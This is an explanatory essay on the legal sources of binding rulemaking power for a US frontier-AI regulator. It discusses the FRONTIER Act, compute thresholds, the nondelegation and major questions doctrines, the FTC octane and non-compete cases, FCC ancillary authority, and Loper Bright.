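# Where a Frontier-AI Regulator Gets the Power to Make Binding Rules

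## What is rulemaking power, and why would a frontier-AI regulator need it?

Rulemaking power is the legal authority to issue general rules that bind people outside government. Legislatures have it as a matter of course. Ministries, commissions and agencies mostly get it from a legislature through an enabling statute, an act that creates an agency or gives an existing one its powers. Much everyday law is made this way. American airlines, banks and drug makers must follow thousands of pages of rules that Congress never voted on, written by agencies that Congress set up.

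Several governments want to extend this kind of rulemaking to frontier AI. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, noted that the United States still has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. The most developed attempt at one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with the power to make rules. The bill is not law, and its text is still changing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report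 that Trahan is reworking it and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. On 19 November she published an outline of the new version but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July text is the one to examine for now.

### One duty in six legal forms

Suppose a government wants every developer to test a new frontier model before releasing it for cyber capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computer systems. That policy can take at least six legal forms.

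| Form | What the cyber-testing duty looks like | What follows if a developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature forbids anyone to release an untested frontier model | The penalty in the act |
| Binding rule | An agency, using power under an act, tells all developers to test, and how | A penalty, provided the agency had the power |
| Order | An agency tells one named company to test one model | A penalty for that company alone |
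| Licence condition | A company needs a licence to release models, and the licence requires testing | Loss of the licence, or a lesser sanction |
| Guidance | An agency publishes its view of good testing | Nothing directly |
| Voluntary standard | A standards body publishes a test method for companies to adopt if they like | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to setting all the rules in the statute itself. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer above a set level of computing power would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release, and violators would face steep daily fines. Someone at the Department would still have to choose the tests.

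US lawyers call binding rules legislative rules, and British lawyers call them secondary legislation. The EU equivalents are delegated acts, which supplement or amend the less essential parts of a law, and implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying it out. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that an EU "Regulation", despite its name, is a statute in this scheme.

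An order binds only the company it is addressed to. If an agency orders one company to test its next model, a competitor can still release an equally capable model untested, and break no law unless a statute or rule already covers it. Penalties after the event also have limited use, because nobody can reliably take back a released model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model) to approved researchers only. Anderljung and colleagues record that users had posted them on several websites within a week. A licence works earlier, because the developer must satisfy the regulator before it acts. Governments already license aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities. But an agency that writes an identical testing condition into every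 licence has in effect made a rule, and a court may well ask where it got the power to do so.

Guidance and standards need the least legal authority, which is partly why they are popular. Early in the summer of 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call (2026) describes those reviews as voluntary, so a developer that declines one breaks no rule. Standards can still gain legal force from other sources. In the EU, Schuett and colleagues explain, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law.

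### Where the power comes from

Lawyers trace an agency's power to make rules to four possible sources. The safest is an express grant, which is statutory text that authorizes rules on a named subject. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act contains several. One would require the Under Secretary to issue "regulations establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days of enactment. A framework is a developer's written protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and it must cover how the developer assesses each model for dangerous capabilities and then decides whether to deploy it. Under the bill, helping someone build a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if the harm is large enough, so a rule on cyber testing would probably fall within this grant.

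A general grant is looser, allowing whatever rules are "necessary to carry out" an act without specifying their subject. The same bill includes a limited version in its provisions on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to assess developers' safety measures. It lists specific topics for the licensing rules, then adds a catch-all for any others "reasonably necessary" to run the scheme. The sponsors evidently wanted to sound modest about these powers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes them all as "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". Notice and comment is the usual US procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft and answers the public's objections.

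Implied power is power that no statute expressly grants but that a court infers from an agency's duties or other powers. For example, Congress told the US Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". It defined the phrase too loosely to settle every case and never expressly told the Department to define it further. In 2010 the Department did so anyway, setting the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower is not small, and in 2011 a federal court upheld the Department's definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), which discusses the case, suggests that the Department would have a harder time today, since the Supreme Court has stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A similar dispute could arise over AI if an act banned the release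 of "inadequately tested" frontier models and put an agency in charge of enforcement, but was silent about rules. If the agency then published a compulsory list of cyber tests, a court might have to decide whether the job of enforcing the ban includes the power to define it.

Inherent power is power the executive is said to hold by virtue of its office, without any statute. It is the boldest claim of the four. A president who ordered all developers to run cyber tests and cited only the presidency as authority would be relying on it. Asking developers to run the tests voluntarily requires much less authority.

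### Has the legislature given the power, and may it?

People who argue about whether an agency "can" regulate AI often confuse two questions. The first is whether the legislature has given the agency that power, which depends on the wording of a statute. The second is whether the constitution allows the legislature to delegate that power at all.

A rule can fail because Congress never gave the agency power to make it, or because the Constitution did not allow Congress to give that power away. If Congress told the Commerce Department to study the cyber risks of AI, and Commerce responded with a binding testing rule, the rule would very likely fail because Congress had asked only for a study. A court would not need to consider the Constitution. If Congress instead told Commerce to make any rules about AI that it pleased, Congress would clearly have meant to hand over the power. The dispute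 would then be about the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power Congress may give away. On current law that limit is mild. The statute has to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

The distinction matters to anyone drafting a law because the remedies differ. A legislature can supply a missing grant of power by adding a sentence to the statute. A longer or clearer grant may not overcome a constitutional objection, and legislators may have to make more of the decisions themselves. In some countries the constitutional question hardly comes up. Schuett and colleagues note, for example, that the United Kingdom does not rank constitutional law above acts of parliament. In the United States, the major questions doctrine makes the distinction less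 clear. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power of vast economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* classes the doctrine with the constitutional limits, but in practice a court applies it by asking how clearly Congress authorized the power.

A rule that exceeds the agency's legal power is ultra vires ("beyond the powers"). A developer that objects to the cyber-testing rule can sue the agency on this ground, and the judge will then decide whether the statute allows the agency to require cyber testing, not whether the testing is wise. If the statute does not allow it, US courts will ordinarily set the rule aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies must act. The rule then has no legal force, usually for the whole industry and not just the company that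 sued, and the agency cannot fine anyone for skipping the test. The enabling statute remains in force, and the agency may try a narrower rule or ask the legislature for more power. Judges can also strike down only part of a rule, and US courts sometimes leave a defective rule in place while the agency fixes it. Leaving the rule in place makes more sense when the problem is bad procedure or thin reasoning, because the agency cannot fix a lack of power by itself.

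### Why a number in a statute goes stale

A statute that changes once a decade is adequate for most fields of regulation, but probably not for frontier AI. The best illustration is the computing threshold that lawmakers keep using to define it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. At the time, the most capable models had used about half that amount or less. California legislators put the same number in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 uses it again.

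The models that a fixed computing threshold covers have changed over time. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and as training methods improve, a developer can reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. SB 1047 shows how hard it is to draft around this problem. An early version also covered any future model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording keeps up with progress, but someone has to decide each year which models qualify. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that if a federal statute used such wording, an agency that tried to decide this without explicit authority would invite a lawsuit. The final version of SB 1047 dropped the clause and added a floor of $100 million in training cost. A regulator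 could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure. As computing gets cheaper, a model trained on well over 10^26 operations might cost less than $100 million and fall outside such a law.

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found no robust and comprehensive set of methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and called for standard-setting that could iterate quickly. A legislature that had written a test of cyber capabilities into law that year would have had very little to choose from. An agency can revise a rule without winning a majority in two chambers, and it can hire experts. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he criticised a clause that would block state AI laws for that long.

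### The case for making legislators decide

Agencies are faster than Congress, but they can still be slow. A US rule takes from several months to several years to get from proposal to final text, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds months more, although agencies can skip some steps for good cause. The standard example of an outdated definition comes from agency rules. In the 1990s, US export controls identified supercomputers by how many theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold. The Clinton administration had the power to revise it and did so repeatedly, but the measure itself eventually became useless, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

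Another danger is capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk seems high in frontier AI because the companies have most of the expertise and nearly all of the information. The FRONTIER Act seems designed to guard against capture of the private verifiers, who would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry to get a licence. An agency might also regulate too much, and a vague mandate makes that easier. Officials who can tighten rules in months can loosen them just as quickly, and a president can end an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

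These worries stem from the democratic objection that a broad enough grant of rulemaking power leaves unelected officials to decide which models the law covers. Passing a statute is slow and difficult, but the effort gives the rules legitimacy. It also makes them more durable, because several of the legal challenges that can defeat a regulation are not available against an act of Congress.

These objections are stronger for some decisions than for others. Deciding whether developers must test a model before release means choosing who bears the risk and how much delay the public will accept, and it is hard to see why an official should make that choice alone. The objections are weaker for deciding which cyber tests count this year, because a list written by the legislature would probably be out of date by the next session. US statutes often set a broad definition and leave the detailed one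 to a regulation that the agency can revise.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

Whoever writes the requirement also has to choose how specific to make it. In this debate a "rule" is a specific instruction and a "principle" is a broad one, though either can be legally binding. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The AI counterparts would be a duty to evaluate every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release, perhaps by a set protocol, and a duty to keep such systems "safe and secure". Rules are easier to obey and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and tempt companies to game them, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Principles last longer and leave developers, who know most about good practice, to work out what it is, but they are less certain and more expensive to enforce. Schuett and colleagues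 would begin mainly with principles under close supervision, urgently build up the regulator's expertise, and expect the regime to become more specific as good practice settles. Their case depends on assumptions that a reader could dispute, including that developers are best placed to innovate on safety and can cope with legal uncertainty. They concede that a reader who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed requirements towards principles, after the detailed ones had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. A legislature that starts with principles must still decide what power to give the regulator. If the regulator is to turn "safe and secure" into a compulsory cyber test three years later, the act must already authorise it to do so, or it will have to ask the legislature for that authority.

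## Can a US federal agency make binding rules without an express grant?

A US federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, had tried to make states use its method of depreciating telephone equipment when they set local phone rates, arguing that the states' methods would frustrate federal policy. The Court ruled for the states because Congress had left local rates to them. Judges still rely on the "no power to act" language, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas did in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024) when it struck down a federal ban on non-compete agreements.

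An agency with no grant cannot make binding rules, however useful they would be. Most disputes involve agencies that can cite something, such as a loose clause about "rules and regulations" or a broad duty to oversee some part of the economy. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts read such wording as granting a great deal of power. Some courts have since become more skeptical of that reading.

### Laws that look like a grant

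The Administrative Procedure Act, which applies across the federal government, lays down the notice-and-comment procedure that most US rules go through, but it does not give agencies the power to make rules. Section 558(b) allows a substantive rule (one that governs outsiders' conduct) only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The delegation has to come from some other statute, so a rule can be void even if the agency followed the procedure exactly.

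The other candidate is 5 U.S.C. 301, known as the housekeeping statute, which lets the head of a department issue regulations on the department's operations, staff conduct and records. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler, a government contractor, sued to stop officials from publicly releasing data it had been required to give them on its employment of women and minorities. The government cited section 301 as one source of authority for the regulations it relied on to justify the release. The Supreme Court held that section 301 covers an agency's internal organization and procedure and gives no power to make substantive rules. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore use it to tell Commerce staff how to store a developer's test results, but not to require the developer to run the tests.

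A president cannot give an agency this power by order either. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and the government's lawyers relied on the president's general constitutional powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Black's majority opinion held that such an order needs a basis in an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, under which the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

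Without a supporting statute, a presidential order for compulsory cyber tests would be legally doubtful at best under Jackson's scheme and would have no legal basis under Black's. Presidents can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, as many executive orders do, but they cannot give an agency a power over private companies that Congress has withheld.

### General grants and the "reasonably related" test

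Congress rarely leaves rulemaking out of a regulatory statute. It usually adds a general grant that does not list the subjects the rules may cover. Merrill and Watts (2002), in *Agency Rules with the Force of Law*, cite a report that counted more than 190 federal statutes with such wording by January 1935. These grants are the closest thing in US federal law to a standing implied power.

For a long time courts read general grants of rulemaking power generously. The leading case is *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973). The Truth in Lending Act required businesses to tell customers what credit would cost them, and it let the Federal Reserve Board "prescribe regulations to carry out the purposes" of the act. To stop sellers from hiding the cost of credit in the price, the Board required disclosure from merchants whose customers paid in more than four instalments, even if the merchants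 charged no separate interest. A company that sold magazine subscriptions by instalment objected that Congress had written the act for transactions with a finance charge, and that the Board had extended it to others.

The Supreme Court sided with the Board. It held that when a statute lets an agency make the rules necessary to carry it out, a rule is valid if it is "reasonably related to the purposes of the enabling legislation". The Court did not expect Congress to list every evasion in advance, since legislators create agencies partly because they cannot foresee such things. If an AI statute required developers to report dangerous capabilities and contained a general grant of rulemaking power, a rule requiring them to run particular tests first would probably meet this standard, since a developer can hardly report a capability it never looked for.

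In *Mourning*, the seller disputed how far the Board's rules could reach, but everyone accepted that the Board could make rules with legal force. The case's test for whether a rule fits the purposes of an act is therefore little help if "rules and regulations" in that act means only procedural rules, such as those on filing deadlines and hearings.

### The octane case

A few weeks after *Mourning*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took up that problem in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition. The Federal Register (1971), the government's official journal, lists an FTC rule that made it an unfair trade practice and an unfair method of competition not to post octane ratings on gasoline pumps. Two trade associations and 34 refining companies sued, and they won in the trial court in 1972. *Denial of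 FTC Rulemaking Powers* records the court's holding that the FTC had no authority to issue rules with the effect of substantive law.

Two sections of the FTC Act mattered. Section 5 prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the same section, the FTC enforces the prohibition by filing a complaint, holding a hearing, making findings and ordering the offender to stop. Section 6 lists further powers, most of them investigative. Paragraph (g) allows the FTC to classify corporations and to "make rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out the provisions" of the act. The refiners argued that this rulemaking clause covered only procedure and investigations, and that Congress meant the FTC to work out what was unfair one case at a time.

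In *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973), Judge J. Skelly Wright upheld the FTC's power to make binding rules. He began with the text of the FTC Act. Section 5 describes hearings as the way to stop an offender, but it does not make them the only way to define an offence. Section 6(g) allows rules to carry out the act, including section 5, and does not limit those rules to procedure. Wright admitted that earlier Supreme Court cases on the FTC's powers might support only procedural rules.

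So Wright looked to other agencies. The Supreme Court had let the FCC use a similar general grant to regulate contracts between networks and local stations, and had later let it reject some licence applicants by rule, without the hearing that its statute described. Wright could also cite *Mourning*. The refiners replied that the FTC was different because it prosecuted offenders and did not license companies or set their prices. Wright called that "but a quibble". He reasoned that an agency that can forbid unfair practices across nearly all of American business already has a regulator's influence, whether it uses rules or lawsuits.

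Wright also thought rules were fairer, because everyone in an industry can comment on a draft rule, whereas a lawsuit imposes a new duty on one company while its competitors carry on as before. Rules are also faster. Without the octane rule, the FTC might have to prove in each case that an unmarked pump harmed consumers or competition, but with the rule, the hearing would mainly be about whether the pump had a label. He connected this to Congress's reasons for creating the FTC in 1914, when supporters of both a strong and a weak commission complained that courts were slow, inexpert and unclear.

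Wright had the most trouble with the FTC's history. The FTC had not claimed the power to make substantive rules until 1962, and had at times said it lacked that power. Wright answered that a power does not lapse through disuse. Congress had also passed several statutes giving the FTC rulemaking power over particular products, including wool in 1939, furs in 1951 and packaging in 1967, which suggested that it had no general power to make rules about unfair practices. Wright found this argument "more troubling". He replied that Congress might have acted out of caution, to prevent lawsuits, and he pointed to a 1966 House committee report that treated the FTC's general power as an open question. Congress could repeal the grant if it disliked the result.

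The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not let the FTC fine a gas station for breaking the octane rule without first bringing a complaint and holding a hearing, and Wright said the agency must give a company the chance to show that special circumstances justified a waiver. He also said repeatedly that he was applying the plain words of section 6(g), and did not claim to derive the power from a duty alone. An agency without such a clause could not make that argument. His reasoning is weakest where it relies on policy arguments, because showing that rules are quicker and fairer than lawsuits gives Congress a reason to grant the power but is only modest evidence that it did so in 1914.

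### The sanction as a signal

For almost thirty years, lawyers treated the octane case as settling the question for most agencies. Merrill and Watts then studied the old statutes and concluded that Congress had followed a drafting convention from roughly the First World War to the end of the New Deal. They argue that a general grant gave an agency power to make binding rules if the same statute set a sanction for breaking them, such as a fine, a criminal penalty or the loss of a licence. Without such a sanction, the grant covered only procedural rules and statements of the agency's own interpretation.

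Some of the statutes clearly follow the convention. Under the Warehouse Act of 1916, the Secretary of Agriculture could suspend the licences of warehouse operators who broke his rules, and the Federal Water Power Act of 1920 made it a crime to break the rules of the Federal Power Commission. Merrill and Watts find traces of the convention in a statute from as late as 1967. Merrill, in *The Secret History of the Administrative State*, adds that a large government study of administrative procedure in the late 1930s referred to it several times. These references are better evidence than the statutory pattern alone because they suggest that officials of the period knew about the convention. Applying it to the major agencies, Merrill concludes that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Social Security Administration had binding power under their general grants, as did the FCC over broadcasting,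 but that the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Labor Relations Board did not.

Merrill and Watts suggest that lawyers forgot the convention because no appeals court had to rule on the question while Congress was following it, and American lawyers learn administrative law mostly from appeals court opinions. Textbooks left the convention out, and later litigants never raised it, even when it would have helped them. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the first major binding rule the Labor Board had made since its creation in 1935, and no justice asked whether the Board had the power to make one.

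Merrill calls Wright's decision, and later ones extending the same reading to the FDA, "shameful", and accuses the judges of ignoring an answer they knew to be right. That charge is hard to reconcile with his own finding that the convention had been forgotten. Wright did know that the FTC had long disclaimed the power, but he explained at length why he thought the disclaimers were wrong.

Using the convention today raises a more serious difficulty. Merrill guesses that Congress preferred a coded signal to plain words because openly delegating lawmaking was controversial, and a code was less likely to attract opponents' attention. If he is right, the convention may be better evidence of what the drafters meant than of what the members who voted thought they were approving. It is also little help in interpreting a statute written in 2026 by people who have probably never heard of it.

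Merrill and Watts thought there were strong arguments for making the convention a general rule of interpretation, but warned that doing so after so many years would almost certainly upset people who had relied on the existing reading, above all in the industries that the FDA regulates. Merrill would ideally require Congress to state expressly that it is giving an agency power to make rules with the force of law, but he fears that this too would now be "too disruptive". He instead asks courts to demand clear evidence of congressional intent, and he would not count the usual "rules and regulations" wording as enough. The reliance argument protects old agencies much better than new ones. No one has relied on the rules of an AI regulator that does not yet exist, so a court could read its statute strictly without causing that disruption.

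### The non-compete rule

In April 2024, the FTC relied on section 6(g) again to issue a rule banning nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, on the ground that they are an unfair method of competition. It estimated that these agreements covered about 30 million people, or one in five American workers. Ryan, a Texas company, sued the day the FTC adopted the rule, and business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce joined the case.

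Merrill (2023), in *Antitrust Rulemaking*, had already argued that the FTC had no such power on an ordinary reading of its statute. He acknowledged that courts often assume similar wording does grant it. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court let the health department require staff at facilities with Medicare or Medicaid funding to be vaccinated, although the dissenting justices objected that the department relied on a provision about "efficient administration".

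The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed with the challengers in August 2024 and set the rule aside nationwide. It quoted Wright's starting point, that what counts is "what Congress has said it can do", but read the same half-sentence the opposite way. The court noted that the claimed power appears in the second half of the seventh item in a list of twelve mostly investigative powers, which would be an odd place for Congress to put authority over the whole economy. It also adopted the Merrill and Watts convention, reading Section 6(g) to cover only housekeeping rules because the section sets no penalty for breaking the FTC's rules.

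The court had one important piece of evidence that Wright did not. In 1975 Congress gave the FTC express power to make rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and required extra procedures for them. Congress also provided that the statute did not affect "any authority" the FTC had to make rules on unfair competition. The FTC took this as confirmation that it had such authority. The court replied that a clause preserving whatever authority exists does not create any. I think most readers would agree that the clause itself is neutral, but the rest of the 1975 statute weakens the FTC's case, because on the FTC's reading Congress carefully restricted its consumer-protection rules yet left it free to make competition rules with fewer safeguards.

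The opinion is less convincing where the court calls section 6(g) "indeed a 'housekeeping statute'". The court took the term from *Chrysler*, where the Supreme Court used it for 5 U.S.C. 301, which concerns the internal running of departments. Section 6(g) allows rules for carrying out an act that regulates private business, so the comparison needs more argument than the court gave. The court also found the rule arbitrary and poorly reasoned, which would have been enough to defeat it even if the FTC had the power to make it.

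Judges disagreed about the FTC's power in the summer of 2024. In July, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to suspend the rule because it thought section 6(g) probably did authorize binding competition rules. In August, a federal court in Florida accepted that general point but blocked the rule for the company that had sued, under the major questions doctrine. The Texas decision came less than a week later.

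An appeals court might have resolved the conflict, but the FTC's leadership changed first. On 5 September 2025 the FTC voted 3 to 1 to drop its appeals in the Texas and Florida cases and accept the loss of the rule. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the rule's illegality "patently obvious" and promised to pursue abusive non-compete agreements through individual cases. He had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2024. In February 2026 the FTC removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations in a notice titled *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule*.

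As a result, the octane decision remains the law in the D.C. Circuit, but a trial court in Texas has rejected its conclusion, and no higher court has reviewed the disagreement. Companies challenging a federal rule can often choose where to sue, and an AI developer would probably avoid Washington if its case depended on a general grant. The octane rule no longer needs section 6(g), because Congress has since passed a statute that specifically requires fuel ratings on pumps. The FTC enforces that statute through a rule that has brought in civil penalties.

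### The FCC's ancillary authority

The FCC is the best example of an agency extending its reach to a technology its statute did not mention. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the FCC detailed powers over broadcasting and telephones, but not over cable television, which spread in the 1960s. A San Diego broadcaster complained that cable companies were importing stations from Los Angeles and drawing away its audience, and the FCC restricted the practice. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to do so. The act covered all interstate communication by wire or radio, and the Court allowed the FCC to regulate cable as far as was "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibilities for broadcast television. If cable undermined local stations, the FCC could not do the job Congress had expressly given it.

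The FCC's ancillary authority comes closer to implied power than anything in the FTC cases, though the FCC still had some text to rely on. Section 4(i) of its statute, which Merrill and Watts quote among their examples of general grants, allows rules "as may be necessary in the execution of its functions". Ancillary authority is an argument about how much that clause can cover when the subject of the rule is new.

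Courts soon set limits. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down FCC rules that made cable operators set aside channels for the public. The act forbade the FCC to impose that kind of open-access duty on broadcasters, and the Court would not let it impose one on cable operators either. The FCC's most instructive defeat came in *Comcast Corp. v. FCC* (D.C. Cir. 2010). In 2008 the FCC had ruled against Comcast, an internet provider, for interfering with its customers' use of file-sharing software, although the agency had no express authority over how internet providers handle traffic.

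The D.C. Circuit required that the subject fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction and that the regulation be reasonably ancillary to a responsibility Congress had given the FCC by statute. Comcast conceded the first condition, since the internet is plainly communication by wire. The FCC lost on the second. It relied heavily on passages where Congress had declared national policy, including a wish to promote the continued development of the internet. The court held that a declaration of policy does not by itself create a responsibility. Policy statements can help a court understand an agency's actual powers, but an agency that could regulate anything related to a policy goal would have almost no limits.

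*Comcast* concerned an order against one company. Its reasoning applies at least as strongly to a general rule, because the agency would then be regulating the whole industry without statutory authority.

### An agency told only to "promote safety"

Suppose Congress created an Office of AI Safety, told it to "promote the safety of frontier AI", and wrote nothing about rules. If the Office then ordered all developers to run its cyber tests before releasing a model, it would almost certainly lose in court. The octane decision would not help, because the Office's statute has no provision like section 6(g) to interpret. Ancillary authority would also fail, because the tests would have to support a more specific job that Congress had assigned, and "promote safety" is much closer to the policy statements in *Comcast* than to the FCC's duties over broadcasting. The Office could still publish its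 tests and ask developers to use them.

Adding a general grant would help the Office less than one might expect. The FTC could argue that its octane rule defined conduct Congress had already made illegal, but a statute that tells an agency to promote safety makes nothing illegal. A court could therefore read "rules necessary to carry out this act" as covering only how the Office runs its voluntary programme, perhaps including the conditions a developer must accept to join. The Office would cite *Mourning* and argue that compulsory tests are reasonably related to safety. The tests are related to safety, but so is almost any restriction on AI, and since *Loper Bright* in 2024 a court would decide the question without deferring to the Office's view.

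The question would be closer if the statute required the Office to enforce a ban on releasing "inadequately tested" models but still did not mention rules. Wright's arguments about speed and fairness would apply fully, but the statute would lack the text he relied on. It would be safer for the Office to enforce the ban case by case and let its decisions gradually define adequate testing. The Supreme Court accepted in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that agencies may develop policy this way. This approach would be slow, and it would be unfair to the first defendant in the way Wright described.

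If Congress enacted the ban along with a general grant of rulemaking power and a penalty for breaking the Office's rules, the rule on cyber tests would have a decent chance even before the Texas court. The penalty would show that Congress expected the rules to bind, even if its drafters didn't know about the old convention. The developers' lawyers would then have to argue about how far the grant extends.

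## How do US courts read a grant once Congress has made one?

Even when a statute lets an agency make binding rules, the agency must show that the statute covers the rule in dispute. A company that sues can argue that the statute does not authorize the rule, that a rule this important needs clearer authorization, or that the Constitution did not allow Congress to delegate so much power. Courts apply a different test to each argument and usually consider them in that order.

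A court first reads the statute to work out what power Congress delegated, since it cannot otherwise decide whether Congress delegated too much. If the statute does not cover the rule, the agency loses. The major questions doctrine is part of this first step because it raises the standard of clarity the statute must meet. The court needs the nondelegation doctrine only if the statute does grant the power. A rule that passes all three tests can still fail because the agency reasoned badly.

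### What *Loper Bright* ended

From 1984 to 2024, agencies had a large advantage at the first stage. It came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a case about the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision to let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single "stationary source". The Supreme Court set out two steps for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. If Congress had settled the precise question, the judge applied its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if she would have read the statute differently.

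The case that ended *Chevron* was about who pays for observers on fishing boats. A federal statute lets the government require boats to carry observers, and it names three situations in which a particular group must pay for them. None of the three covers Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service told the owners of those boats to pay anyway, citing the whole statute as its authority rather than a specific provision. Two appeals courts relied on *Chevron* to uphold the rule.

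In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron*. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves and may not defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous. Because the holding rests on a statute and not on the Constitution, Congress could in principle change it. The Court also rejected the argument that Congress must have wanted agencies, as the experts, to have the last word on unclear technical terms. An AI regulator therefore could not claim the final say over an undefined term like "frontier model" simply because its staff know more about training runs than judges do.

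The agency's opinion still counts as evidence. Under an older case, *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), its weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and whether the agency has held to it over time. A new AI regulator could benefit by publishing its reading of the statute soon after enactment and keeping to it, though that may be hard in a field where the agency will want to change its mind.

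How much *Loper Bright* changed is debatable. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, and *Loper Bright* left in place earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) noted that some people doubted the decision had changed much. Those doubts come mostly from two paragraphs in which the Court described what it was keeping.

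### What it kept

Congress sometimes leaves a choice to an agency on purpose, and in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court told judges to respect that delegation. The Court's examples were statutes in which Congress expressly tells an agency to define a term, lets it "fill up the details" of a scheme, or tells it to regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

In one of the Court's examples, companies must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard", and the statute leaves the Commission to define that phrase by regulation. A judge reviewing the definition checks that Congress could constitutionally delegate the choice, determines the limits of the delegation, and makes sure that the agency engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within those limits. For the last step, the agency must show that it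 considered the relevant factors and that its choice follows rationally from the facts it found. The judge does not ask whether she would have chosen the same definition.

An AI statute could use almost the same wording by requiring developers to report any capability that could create a catastrophic risk "as defined by regulations" of the agency. The Department of Energy had no such wording to rely on when it defined "small electric motors".

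### Whether implicit delegation survives

*Chevron* treated ambiguity in a statute as an implicit delegation, on the theory that Congress would have wanted the agency to resolve it. The Court in *Loper Bright* called that presumption a fiction. Scholars disagree about whether the decision also ruled out implicit delegation where there is real evidence that Congress meant to delegate.

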